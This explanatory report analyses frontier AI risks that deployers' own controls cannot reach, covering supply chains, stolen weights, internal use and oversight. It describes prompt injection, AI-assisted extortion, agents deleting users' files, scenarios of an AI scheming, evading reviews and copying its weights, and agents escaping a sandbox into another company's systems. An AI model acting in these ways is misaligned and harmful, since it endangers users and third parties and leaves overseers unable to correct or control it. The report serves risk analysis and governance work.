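# Frontier AI risks that controls at the point of use cannot address

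## The stages of an AI model's life and the controls at each

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and far more organisations deploy them. A deployer can decide who may use the system, filter its outputs, limit what it can access, keep records and have a person approve each decision. These use-time controls, which act while a deployed system is in use, prevent many harms. But a model exists for some time before any customer uses it, copies of it may run where no customer is monitoring them, and training may leave it with tendencies that a customer cannot detect. An upstream risk is one that remains even after a given deployer has applied all its own controls perfectly.

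The developer is the organisation that trains a model and first holds it. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model made by someone else in its own product or work. Other organisations involved include chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and firms that supply and label data. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents and found about 9,700 links between such organisations. They treat these links as a network rather than a line, partly because one firm often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a chatbot. "Upstream" is therefore a relative term. A cloud company is upstream of a developer, which is upstream of a bank that uses its model. The names of the roles also vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the bank the "user" and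 keep "deployer" for a firm between the bank and the developer that adapts the model. Legal definitions differ again.

### Training and testing

A frontier AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

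*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the development of an AI model into stages. The developer first gathers data and removes duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then shapes into an assistant in post-training. The developer may train the model further on examples from one field, such as radiology images, or may use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check that a calculation is right or a program runs. Developing a leading system from scratch now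 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few organisations do it.

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it usually does it. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the information, and rewording the request or training the model a little further may bring it out.

During training, the developer can see and change nearly everything, including the data, the rewards and the weights. But the developer can't read the weights as a set of rules, so it finds out what the model can do mostly by testing it. This testing includes evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure particular abilities, and red-teaming, which is a deliberate attempt to draw out harmful behaviour. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommended practices from a non-profit body, advises developers to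 start at a smaller scale, test as they go, and commission independent red-teamers before release. These red-teamers have only the access the developer grants, and they can report problems but not fix them.

Even diligent testing cannot fully rule out dangerous answers. Results depend on the exact examples and wording, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so failing to get a dangerous answer is weak evidence that the model cannot give one. The eventual deployer usually plays no part at this stage, since it has no access to the model and cannot switch it off.

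### Internal use and release

A developer's staff can use a finished model inside the company, for instance on AI research, before the developer sells it or without it ever being sold. During this internal use, the model may well run as an AI agent. An agent is a model with additional software that lets it plan, keep notes, browse the web, run programs and take a series of steps towards a goal. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions. A person sets the goal but the agent works out the means, so what an agent can do in practice depends on its permissions as well as its capabilities.

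When a company uses its own model internally, it is the developer, host and user, so it sets every control on the model. It can watch and stop any run. Outsiders see very little of this use, and Bengio and colleagues single out systems used only inside companies as ones the public and officials know especially little about.

Release takes two main forms. In the first, hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send requests and receive answers through a website or an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Partnership on AI defines this form as one in which the customer does not possess the model, and notes that it lets the provider restrict access and monitor use. The host can inspect requests, close an account and correct a fault for every customer at once. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further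 on their own examples), but the weights remain with the host.

The alternative is to publish the weights for anyone to download. Such an open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Publishing the weights lets a hospital run the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. It also lets researchers study the model closely, and speakers of a minority language adapt it to their needs without paying to train one from scratch. Anyone who downloads the weights becomes the host, and anyone who trains them further becomes a kind of developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's foundation model (a large model that others build on). The original developer can no longer see how the model is used. It can publish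 a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. A hosting site can take down the page, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Integration and use

A model needs other components to become a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A deployer who builds on a hosted model similarly writes standing instructions, connects data sources, chooses which tools the model may use and designs the interface for staff or customers. The deployer can change all of these parts, but can change the model's weights only through whatever fine-tuning the host offers.

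Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how anyone will use them. The organisation using a model understands its own use best but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Commercial confidentiality is one likely reason. Other faults appear only when components from different firms are combined, so nobody knows about them beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that firms that build agents on someone else's model therefore depend on upstream assurances about how it behaves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties in AI supply chains, finds that those who use AI services often see little of what lies upstream, but that large corporate customers can exert notable influence on their suppliers.

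### Use-time controls and who holds them

Use-time controls can usefully be sorted by who holds them, because the holder can also weaken them or turn them off. Some are in the weights. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests, then devises attacks and trains the model to resist those too. The model refuses at the time of use, but the developer trained it to do so months earlier, and every copy of the weights retains that training. (Removing dangerous material from the training data is different because it aims to keep the capability from forming, which leaves less to control.) Whoever hosts the model holds other controls, and the deployer holds the rest.

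| Holder | Control | What it can stop | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through the weights | Trained refusals | Many direct requests for harmful help, wherever the model runs | New tricks; further training by someone who has the weights |
| Host | Filters on requests and answers | Recognisably harmful text, in either direction | Disguised requests |
| Host | Monitoring and closing of accounts | Continued misuse by a customer the host has identified | Harmful tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking parts |
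| Host or deployer | Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Some harmful plans, before the model acts on them | Written reasoning that does not reflect what drives the model |
| Deployer | Limits on users, data and tools | Actions outside the task | Tasks that need the wider access |
| Deployer | Human approval | Bad individual decisions | Work too fast to check; reviewers who trust the system too much |
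| Deployer | Logs, appeals and an off switch | Repetition of a harm, and some of its effects | Harm that nobody can undo |

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model also becomes its host. The model then has no filters or monitoring unless the deployer runs them.

None of these controls is reliable alone. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text crafted to get round its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but for models released up to July 2025, an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The usual response is to combine controls. If a trained refusal and a filter each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. Attackers will look for requests that both miss, so the true rate is probably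 higher, but it should still be lower than for either control alone.

### A bank that uses a hosted model

A hypothetical bank that lends to small businesses can serve as an example. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, lending decisions commonly begin when a credit bureau turns income, debts and repayment history into a score, which the bank feeds into its own "traffic light" model to estimate the risk of default. The bank in this example also pays for access to a hosted frontier model, which reads the applicant's accounts and business plan, writes a summary, and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. A loan officer makes the decision. Real lenders work in much the same way. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a financial technology company whose AI model processes every application and whose officers make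 the final decision. The paper uses the differences between the model's recommendations and the officers' decisions to measure what the officers add.

The model may misread a balance sheet, but the officer has the accounts open and has a fair chance of noticing. An applicant may also hide a line of white text in the business plan with an instruction to recommend approval. The bank has given the model access to that one file and no power to move money or look up other customers, so the hidden text can at most produce a flattering summary, which the officer would still have to believe.

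Bias is harder to control, and review by an officer helps less than one might expect. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) had human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a system programmed for fairness as one that was not. An officer reviewing one file at a time will probably not notice a slight bias against one group of applicants. If the bank logs each recommendation, decision and model version, an analyst can detect the bias by comparing approval rates across thousands of cases, or by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed.

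That is a reason to keep the officer and add other checks. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by an Arizona State University researcher suggesting that complete trust in the AI may not be a lender's best strategy. Appeals give a refused applicant a second review, ideally by someone who has not seen the model's recommendation.

The bank can also suspend the model. Suppose the host updates it and the recommendations shift overnight. The bank reruns a set of old applications, sees the difference, and goes back to the credit score and the traffic light. This works only if the bank still has people who can assess a loan without the model. Taken together, the bank's controls are close to what Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out for those who use high-risk systems. Reed and colleagues summarise the article as following the developer's instructions, providing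 competent human oversight, using good input data, monitoring with logs, and suspending the system when risks emerge.

The bank did all this without knowing how the developer trained the model. It could not have inspected the weights and did not need to, because the model could hurt an applicant only through a decision that the bank itself made, slowly enough for a person to check. The developer would have been worse placed to protect these applicants, because it does not know who they are and, as Reed and colleagues remark, it probably could not predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, make the broader point that many AI harms are not within developers' sole control, because others use general-purpose tools in ways far from what their makers had in mind.

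Suppose the bank carries out all of these measures without a lapse. Somebody could still steal the model's weights from the developer's servers, train out the refusals and run the copy elsewhere. Or an agent inside the developer's own company could do serious damage months before the bank signs its contract. The bank's permissions, reviewers and logs cover only the requests the bank sends, so they cannot prevent harm that doesn't pass through its system.

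## When a risk lies beyond a deployer's control

A risk is upstream of the bank if it would remain even if all of the bank's controls worked perfectly. The same test works for any deployer.

A control works perfectly, in this sense, if it does everything that a control of its kind could do with the access and information the deployer has. At a bank, the loan officer reads each file with full attention, the permissions never fail, and the analysts run every comparison they have reason to run. The officer and analysts still cannot read the model's weights or look for a fault that nobody suspects. If "perfectly" meant with complete knowledge, the officer would catch every mistake the model made, and almost nothing that passes through the bank would count as upstream.

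Some of the remaining risk comes from the bank's own AI system, because the bank has bought a model with a defect it cannot detect. The bank could avoid that risk by giving up the model. But giving up AI would not protect it from risks that arise outside its system, such as a criminal using someone else's model to attack the bank's network.

### One deployer, all deployers and the developer's own service

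The result of the test depends on whose controls one assumes to be perfect. Suppose a criminal wants a frontier model's help in breaking into the bank, and might get it through a coding assistant that a software company has built on a hosted model. The bank cannot see him there, but the software company can, and it can close his account if it monitors its users well enough. The risk is therefore beyond the bank's control but not beyond the control of all deployers together.

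He might instead subscribe to a coding agent that the developer itself sells. He then reaches the model without going through a deployer, so even perfect controls at every bank, hospital and software company would make no difference. The developer can still filter his requests and block his access, because it hosts the model.

Someone might also download or steal a model's weights and run them on their own machines, outside both the deployer's control and the developer's hosted service. The developer may have had earlier chances to prevent this by guarding the weights or not publishing them, but the filters and account bans on its service don't apply to the copy. They also don't prevent accidents during the developer's internal use, which can happen before the service has any customers.

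Read literally, "all deployers together" includes the criminal with the copy, since he uses someone else's model in his work. But he doesn't want to apply any controls, so it would be odd to assume that he applies them perfectly. The phrase therefore has to mean all deployers who are trying to prevent harm.

### Harm to people who deploy nothing

Someone else's AI can hurt a hospital's patients even if the hospital uses no AI itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented case, in which one criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped decide which data to copy, and analysed the victims'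 finances to work out how much to demand. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had given the agent a standing file of instructions that presented the operation as authorised security testing.

Anthropic closed the accounts and began building a filter for this kind of activity. As the host, it could address the risk, though it acted after the thefts. The victims and other deployers could not address it, however carefully they used AI. A victim such as a hospital could have protected itself by updating its remote-access software, which is ordinary network security that it also needs against human intruders.

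The account comes from Anthropic, whose model the criminal used. The company was well placed to see what the agent did, but it also has an interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its models. Its report cannot establish how much the criminal would have achieved without AI.

In other cases, investigators have had to infer from traces that an attacker used AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* reports an attack in September 2026 that encrypted 37 machines across a group of British schools. Bitdefender, the security company that investigated, studied the gaps between the attacker's commands. When a command failed, a small correction followed after 49 seconds and a complete rewrite 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite. At other times the commands came between two and 16 minutes apart, which looks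 more like someone reading the output and thinking. Bitdefender concluded that a person chose the steps and a model handled the retries. That is a reasonable inference, but nobody has identified the model.

Sysdig, another security company, documented an attack it calls JadePuffer, in which an AI agent broke into a server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote the ransom note. According to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*, a person still set up the operation and supplied stolen passwords. Sysdig has not disclosed which model the agent used. Researchers at Microsoft suspect it was a stripped-down open-weight model. If they are right, there was no account that the model's developer could have closed.

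The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 extortion attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a *Financial Times* analysis. Not all of the 2026 attacks involved AI, and people were involved in all of those its researchers analysed. The growth also began before AI tools were widespread, so AI accounts for an unknown share of it.

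Whatever the share, the damage can be serious. Hackers attack health care more than any other sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 attacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. Hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled operations. The count does not link the attacks to AI, but an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would probably affect patients in similar ways.

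AI can also burden people who don't use it, even when its users mean well. In November 2026, researchers at a start-up called Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model not yet available to the public, to help find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that banks, hospitals and airlines rely on. Engadget's *AI found a hole in Java, and it starts with 'AAAAAAAA...'* explains that a string of 64 letter As and an equals sign can crash some machines, and that a skilled attacker can turn the crash into full access. American hospitals then had to search their networks and medical devices for the flaw and install the fix. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospital operations beyond that work. It is much better that Calif, rather than a criminal, found the flaw, but the hospitals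 had no say in when the work arrived. Calif expects some systems to remain unpatched for five to ten years.

Many experts think the people affected by such risks can do the least about them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, 272 experts rated who is vulnerable to each of 24 risks and who is responsible for addressing it. They rated affected people as the most vulnerable group but, for most risks, only minimally to moderately responsible. They rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. These ratings are opinions about who should act and don't measure where harm begins.

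### Upstream risk and frontier-capability risk

Whether a deployer can control a risk is a separate question from whether the risk depends on the abilities of the most capable models, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | Depends on the most capable models | Does not depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream of the deployer | A criminal uses a leading model to extort money from a hospital that has no AI | A lender inherits a bias from a weak model and has no reason to suspect it |
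| Largely within the deployer's control | A capable agent deletes its own user's files | A shop's simple chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy |

The inherited bias shows that an upstream risk need not involve an advanced model. The bank could catch a bias against certain names by changing the names on an application. But a cheap, old model might mark down business plans written in the style of people who learned the language as adults, and an analyst who never thinks to vary the style will not find this bias. If someone suspects it and measures it, the bank can correct for it or drop the model, which brings the risk within the bank's control. JadePuffer may be another example in this cell. If the Microsoft researchers are right, the attackers relied on a model well below the frontier.

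Agents that delete files show the reverse. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. He recovered everything from Dropbox, a file-storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A software developer fared worse, if his Reddit post, which has since disappeared, is accurate. He had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 shortcuts to his live files, and when the agent cleared the folder, it followed them and deleted about 48,000 originals in under two minutes. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he had no remote backup.

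The risk comes from capability in the sense that an older model that only answered questions could not have worked through somebody's files on its own. But both men could have limited the damage without knowing anything about how Anthropic trained the model. Making the original files read-only would have enforced what the instruction to leave them alone only requested. Confining the agent to the test folder might not have been enough, since the shortcuts led out of it. The table includes the word "largely" because neither user could have made the agent itself more careful. Losing a syllabus is not a severe harm, but the same limits apply to the case Tom's Hardware mentions of a Claude agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

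### Why the most capable models became a category of their own

The policy category of frontier AI goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposed rules would cover, and others came from universities and research institutes.

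They chose "could" because a developer has to take many precautions before it knows what a model can do. They also excluded narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules. But the developer of such a tool can foresee the harm, so more targeted rules would suit it better.

At the time, most AI rules and proposals covered particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks because of three problems.

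Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved abruptly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also find new abilities after release. For instance, telling a model to reason step by step makes its answers much better, and giving it a calculator or search engine extends what it can do. A deployer cannot prepare for an ability that nobody has found yet. A regulator who supervises hospitals and power stations may also be supervising the wrong users, because the ability is available to everyone else who uses the model.

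Misuse is also hard to prevent once a model is in use. People keep finding ways around trained refusals, and the harm often depends on context that the developer cannot see. The same persuasive paragraph can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, so stricter blocking stops more legitimate writing along with more propaganda.

The remaining problem is proliferation, the spread of a model or its abilities to people nobody supervises. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so many more people can misuse one than build one. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release.

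These problems correspond roughly to the levels of control. No deployer can guard against an unknown ability, a host can reduce misuse but not end it, and a copy on someone else's machine is outside the hosted service's control. Part of the paper is now out of date. In 2023 the paper said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet its definition. Adevărul reports that by April 2026 Anthropic was limiting access to a model called Mythos because it was so effective at finding security flaws.

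In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that some of the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives people, are by nature unsuited to rules at the point of use. Training builds in the tendency to deceive, users can rarely detect it, and they may be the ones deceived. Their argument carries more weight because they oppose making models the main target of regulation.

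### Two calculations with invented numbers

All the numbers in this part are invented to show how risks from different sources add up. They are not estimates of the real risks.

Suppose that in any year the bank has a 2% chance of serious harm through its own use of AI, 1% through other deployers' use, 0.5% through uncontrolled copies, and 0.5% through an event inside the developer. Assume that these risks are independent, meaning that harm by one route doesn't change the chance of harm by another. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 0.961, so the chance of at least one harm is about 3.9%.

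If the bank's own controls are perfect, the 0.98 becomes 1 and the total falls to about 2.0%. If every deployer's controls are perfect, only the copies and the developer remain, and the total is about 1.0%.

The bank can thus halve its risk by its own efforts, which is well worth doing. But if it has already cut the risk from its own use to 0.1%, the total is about 2.1%, and nearly all of that comes from outside the bank. The calculation slightly overstates how much risk the bank can remove, because it counts harm from defects the bank cannot see as harm that perfect controls on its own use would prevent.

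Assuming that the harms are independent is also generous, because a new way of tricking a model might work at the bank, at other deployers and on stolen copies in the same month. In the extreme case, the rarer harms would occur only in years when the more common ones did.

| Whose controls are perfect | Total if the harms are independent | Total if they overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 3.9% | 2.0% |
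| The bank's | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Every deployer's | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The overlap lowers the chance that anything goes wrong in a given year but raises the chance that several things go wrong together. If harm through the bank's own use and harm through another deployer's use are independent, they coincide in 0.02% of years. With complete overlap, they coincide in 1% of years, 50 times as often.

The other calculation concerns an attacker who is looking for a poorly guarded model. Suppose 200 organisations host the same model, and each has a 99% chance of having adequate controls. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 200 have adequate controls is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. That leaves about an 87% chance of at least one gap, which is all the attacker needs. For a 95% chance of no gaps, each host would need about a 99.97% chance of having adequate controls.

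Now suppose all 200 hosts buy the same safeguards from one supplier, so that either every host is adequately protected or none is. The chance that there is no gap rises to 99%, but in the other 1% of cases every host is vulnerable at once. With ten suppliers serving 20 hosts each, the chance of no gap is about 90%. The average number of inadequate hosts is two in every version. Shared safeguards are therefore better against an attacker who needs only one gap, but worse if the danger is that every host's system fails on the same day.

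Both versions assume that every host is at least trying to maintain adequate controls. If the attacker can run the model on his own machines, he becomes a host with no controls, so the chance that all hosts are adequate is zero, however careful the other 199 are.

### Hard cases

A hospital can control some of a model's medical errors but not others. Suppose it uses a hosted model to draft discharge letters, and a draft gives ten times the right dose of a drug. A doctor with the chart open can catch that, so the error is within the hospital's control. Suppose instead that the model regularly omits a dangerous interaction between two rarely used drugs. The doctor has never encountered the interaction, and the hospital treats only two such patients a year, too few for a pattern to appear in its logs. That error is beyond the hospital's control. The developer may not know about it either, because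 it seldom learns what happened to the patients.

Reed and colleagues suggest that responsibility should depend on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but that the organisation using the model should remain primarily responsible. On that view, the hospital is responsible for the wrong dose and shares responsibility for the missing interaction. Neither error is obviously a frontier-capability risk, because a more capable model might well make fewer such errors.

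Malicious instructions hidden in web pages exploit an upstream weakness, but the damage they do depends on the deployer. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that receives a message containing instructions to send out the user's private data, though the message looks harmless to a person. The deployer cannot train this weakness away, but it can limit what a hijacked agent can do, as the bank did by giving its model access to a single file. An agent that books travel, though, has to read web pages, know the customer's card details and send them to someone. Having a person approve each payment helps, but the deployer cannot remove the access without giving up the task, so more of this risk is upstream as agents become more useful.

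Mass persuasion is a different problem because the propagandist may himself be the deployer. His system does exactly what he wants, his logs are in order, and his staff approve every message. "Perfect controls" must therefore mean controls that would prevent harm to other people, since aQ definition based on the deployer's own ends would count his campaign as free of risk. Even under the stricter definition, an honest deployer can do nothing about the propagandist, and a host sees only the messages that pass through its own service. A campaign split between several hosts and a downloaded model may look innocent to each host. Whether the most capable models matter here depends on how much more persuasive they are than cheaper ones.

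Finally, thousands of deployers may share one flaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a single successful attack on a widely used model could make countless systems across the economy fail. Each deployer can limit its own part of the damage, as the bank does when it goes back to its credit scores. But such plans often depend on other organizations still operating normally. A hospital that has to close its emergency department can send ambulances to another hospital, but this doesn't help if that hospital has also had to suspend the model. Similarly, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can go to another, unless that bank uses the same model and refuses her for the same reason.

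A Microsoft outage in November 2026 gave some idea of this risk when it left hundreds of British hospitals and surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information. It also caused trouble in Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft blamed an internal technical and network-capacity problem, according to The National, but according to Adevărul, US officials linked several recent outages, including Microsoft's, to hurried software updates. Each hospital could prepare for the loss of its own systems, but none could prevent the shared failure. Some laws have a category of "systemic" risk for harms on this scale.

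### The objection that the line is only a matter of degree

A critic could say that these cases undermine the distinction, because hardly any of them belonged entirely on one side. Deployers choose their suppliers, and large customers can press a developer to fix problems. The developer can also make a deployer's job easier or harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it is often helpful to call safety a property of a model, and prefer to see it mainly as a property of the systems and processes around the model. If they are right, every risk is only partly upstream.

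The critic is right about defects that arrive through the deployer's own system. The missing drug interaction becomes less of an upstream risk as the hospital learns more, and it would be foolish to argue over exactly when it stops being one. The test allows for this because its result is an amount of risk and need not be a yes or no.

But the objection doesn't apply to every route. If the bank doubled the number of its reviewers, the chance of someone stealing the weights from the developer wouldn't change. Neither would the chance of an accident during the developer's internal use, and the chance of a stranger misusing the developer's own service would barely change. The deployer has almost no influence over these risks, so asking it to try harder wastes money that could reduce some other risk. Some cases fall between these and the wrong dose, but these risks are still clearly beyond the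 deployer's control.

The point about systems and processes does not put safety back in the deployer's hands either. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the frontier companies, or others to whom they delegate, to build and control most widely used systems for the foreseeable future, and a bank has no more access to those systems than it has to the weights.

The frontier side of the table is harder to define precisely. Anderljung and colleagues admit that they don't know where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, and that their definition is too imprecise for use in a law. The frontier also moves. An ability that only the leading models have this year may be common in two years, and the risk it poses would then fall outside the category even though it is no smaller. A dangerous ability can also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful agent that lacks dangerous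 biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Neither alone may be very dangerous, but the two together could be, and the developer could miss this if it tests them separately.

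## Risks during training, testing and internal use

A model can do damage as soon as someone can run it, and the developer's employees can run it first. Before any customer has access, the model may already be writing software for the developer, attacking practice targets in a security test, or producing training data for its successor.

Training can involve real actions too. To train an agent by reinforcement learning, a developer has to let it act, because the reward depends on what its actions achieve. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it runs many of these actions in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit which programs an agent can run and what it can affect outside. If a sandbox has a gap, an agent may reach other people's computers before the developer has finished training it.

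### Three routes to harm before release

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that a powerful model can endanger the public without leaving the developer. At the time, many developers' safety policies centred on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this approach with the way companies test cars and toys. A crash test makes sense because a car mainly endangers the people who use it and harms nobody while it is in the factory. METR describes three ways an unreleased model could endanger the public.

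Someone could steal a model's weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Testing how the model responds to customers does little to prevent such theft.

An employee could misuse the model, so testing it only after staff have started using it is too late. METR gives no example of an employee doing this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a milder case, from a public chatbot. According to press reports, which an engineer at xAI seemed to confirm, the company's Grok 3 model at one point had a standing instruction to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. If only employees had used the system, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

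An AI agent could also pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR suggests that such an agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of these actions could happen during training.

METR adds that possessing the weights is a risk in itself. A developer can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from its API, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping its staff from using the model, but a thief could still take the weights. Deleting every copy would solve the problem, but few developers will want to delete something that cost so much to train.

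Tests before release can still prevent many harms by outside users, so METR considers them necessary. But in early 2025 its warning about agents was mostly a prediction.

### How developers use their own models

Writing for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, Stix and her co-authors define internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), also counts a company's own use of a released model if the internal version has greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public one.

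Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers use them to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology tasks.

Stix and colleagues expected safeguards to be generally weaker on models used inside companies than on models released to customers. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives staff a reason to remove them, and a tool that customers never see poses less risk to a company's reputation. They also expected internal agents to have far more access than a customer would grant, possibly including the ability to change the code that trains the next model. They called all this speculative because outsiders had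 almost no evidence about what companies did.

Their two main threat scenarios go much further. In one, a company asks an AI system to improve its research. The system does well, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the work, and each time the system quietly gets round one, it makes faster progress and the company rewards it. Eventually it hides what it is doing, which researchers call scheming, and it has enough access that people may struggle to regain control. In the other, the system obeys the few people who control it. They use it to gain economic or political power, or in the extreme case to overthrow a government, while outsiders remain unaware of how capable the system has become.

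Faster progress makes both scenarios worse, as a rough calculation by Stix and colleagues illustrates. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raised this to nine times a year, a year's progress at the old pace would take six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but progress would be only twice as fast. If it were three times as fast, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient in a year, and a year's progress at the old pace would take four months.

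Researchers have observed clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments, so the first scenario has some basis, though it would also require several other things to go wrong together. The paper gives no evidence that anyone has attempted the second scenario. Both are better treated as reasons to monitor internal use than as predictions.

Delaney and colleagues offer a more practical way to judge the danger. They consider two threat vectors: an AI system that misbehaves on its own and an employee who intends harm. For each, they ask about three risk factors, which they call means, motive and opportunity.

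| | An AI system acting on its own | An employee who means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Can it cause the harm and conceal it? | What could the employee do with this model that public models don't allow? |
| Motive | Does it cheat or deceive when nobody seems to be watching? | Has the company vetted the people with access? |
| Opportunity | What can it access, and who monitors it? | Who can use it, and does anyone check the logs? |

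Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that one of these is missing. An argument that the model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. An argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on controls that may fail in unexpected ways, so the developer has to keep attacking them to see whether they hold. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes behave well only while they are being tested.

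The guide leaves out unintentional mistakes, such as faulty code from a model attempting a task that is too hard for it. It covers outside hackers only briefly, because an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than one customers already use.

Companies seldom say how long they use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release in 2023. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, but OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks, from 24 February 2026 until it announced the model on 7 April. Even then, it gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. These figures measure slightly different things, so they don't establish a trend. They also leave out models that companies never intend to release.

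### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal security test, AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran mainly on Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model of comparable scale.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It wanted to know what they could do and what safeguards they would need, so it ran them without the full safeguards that protect its customers. The sandbox was the main barrier, and OpenAI did not run the software it uses elsewhere to monitor agents' written reasoning.

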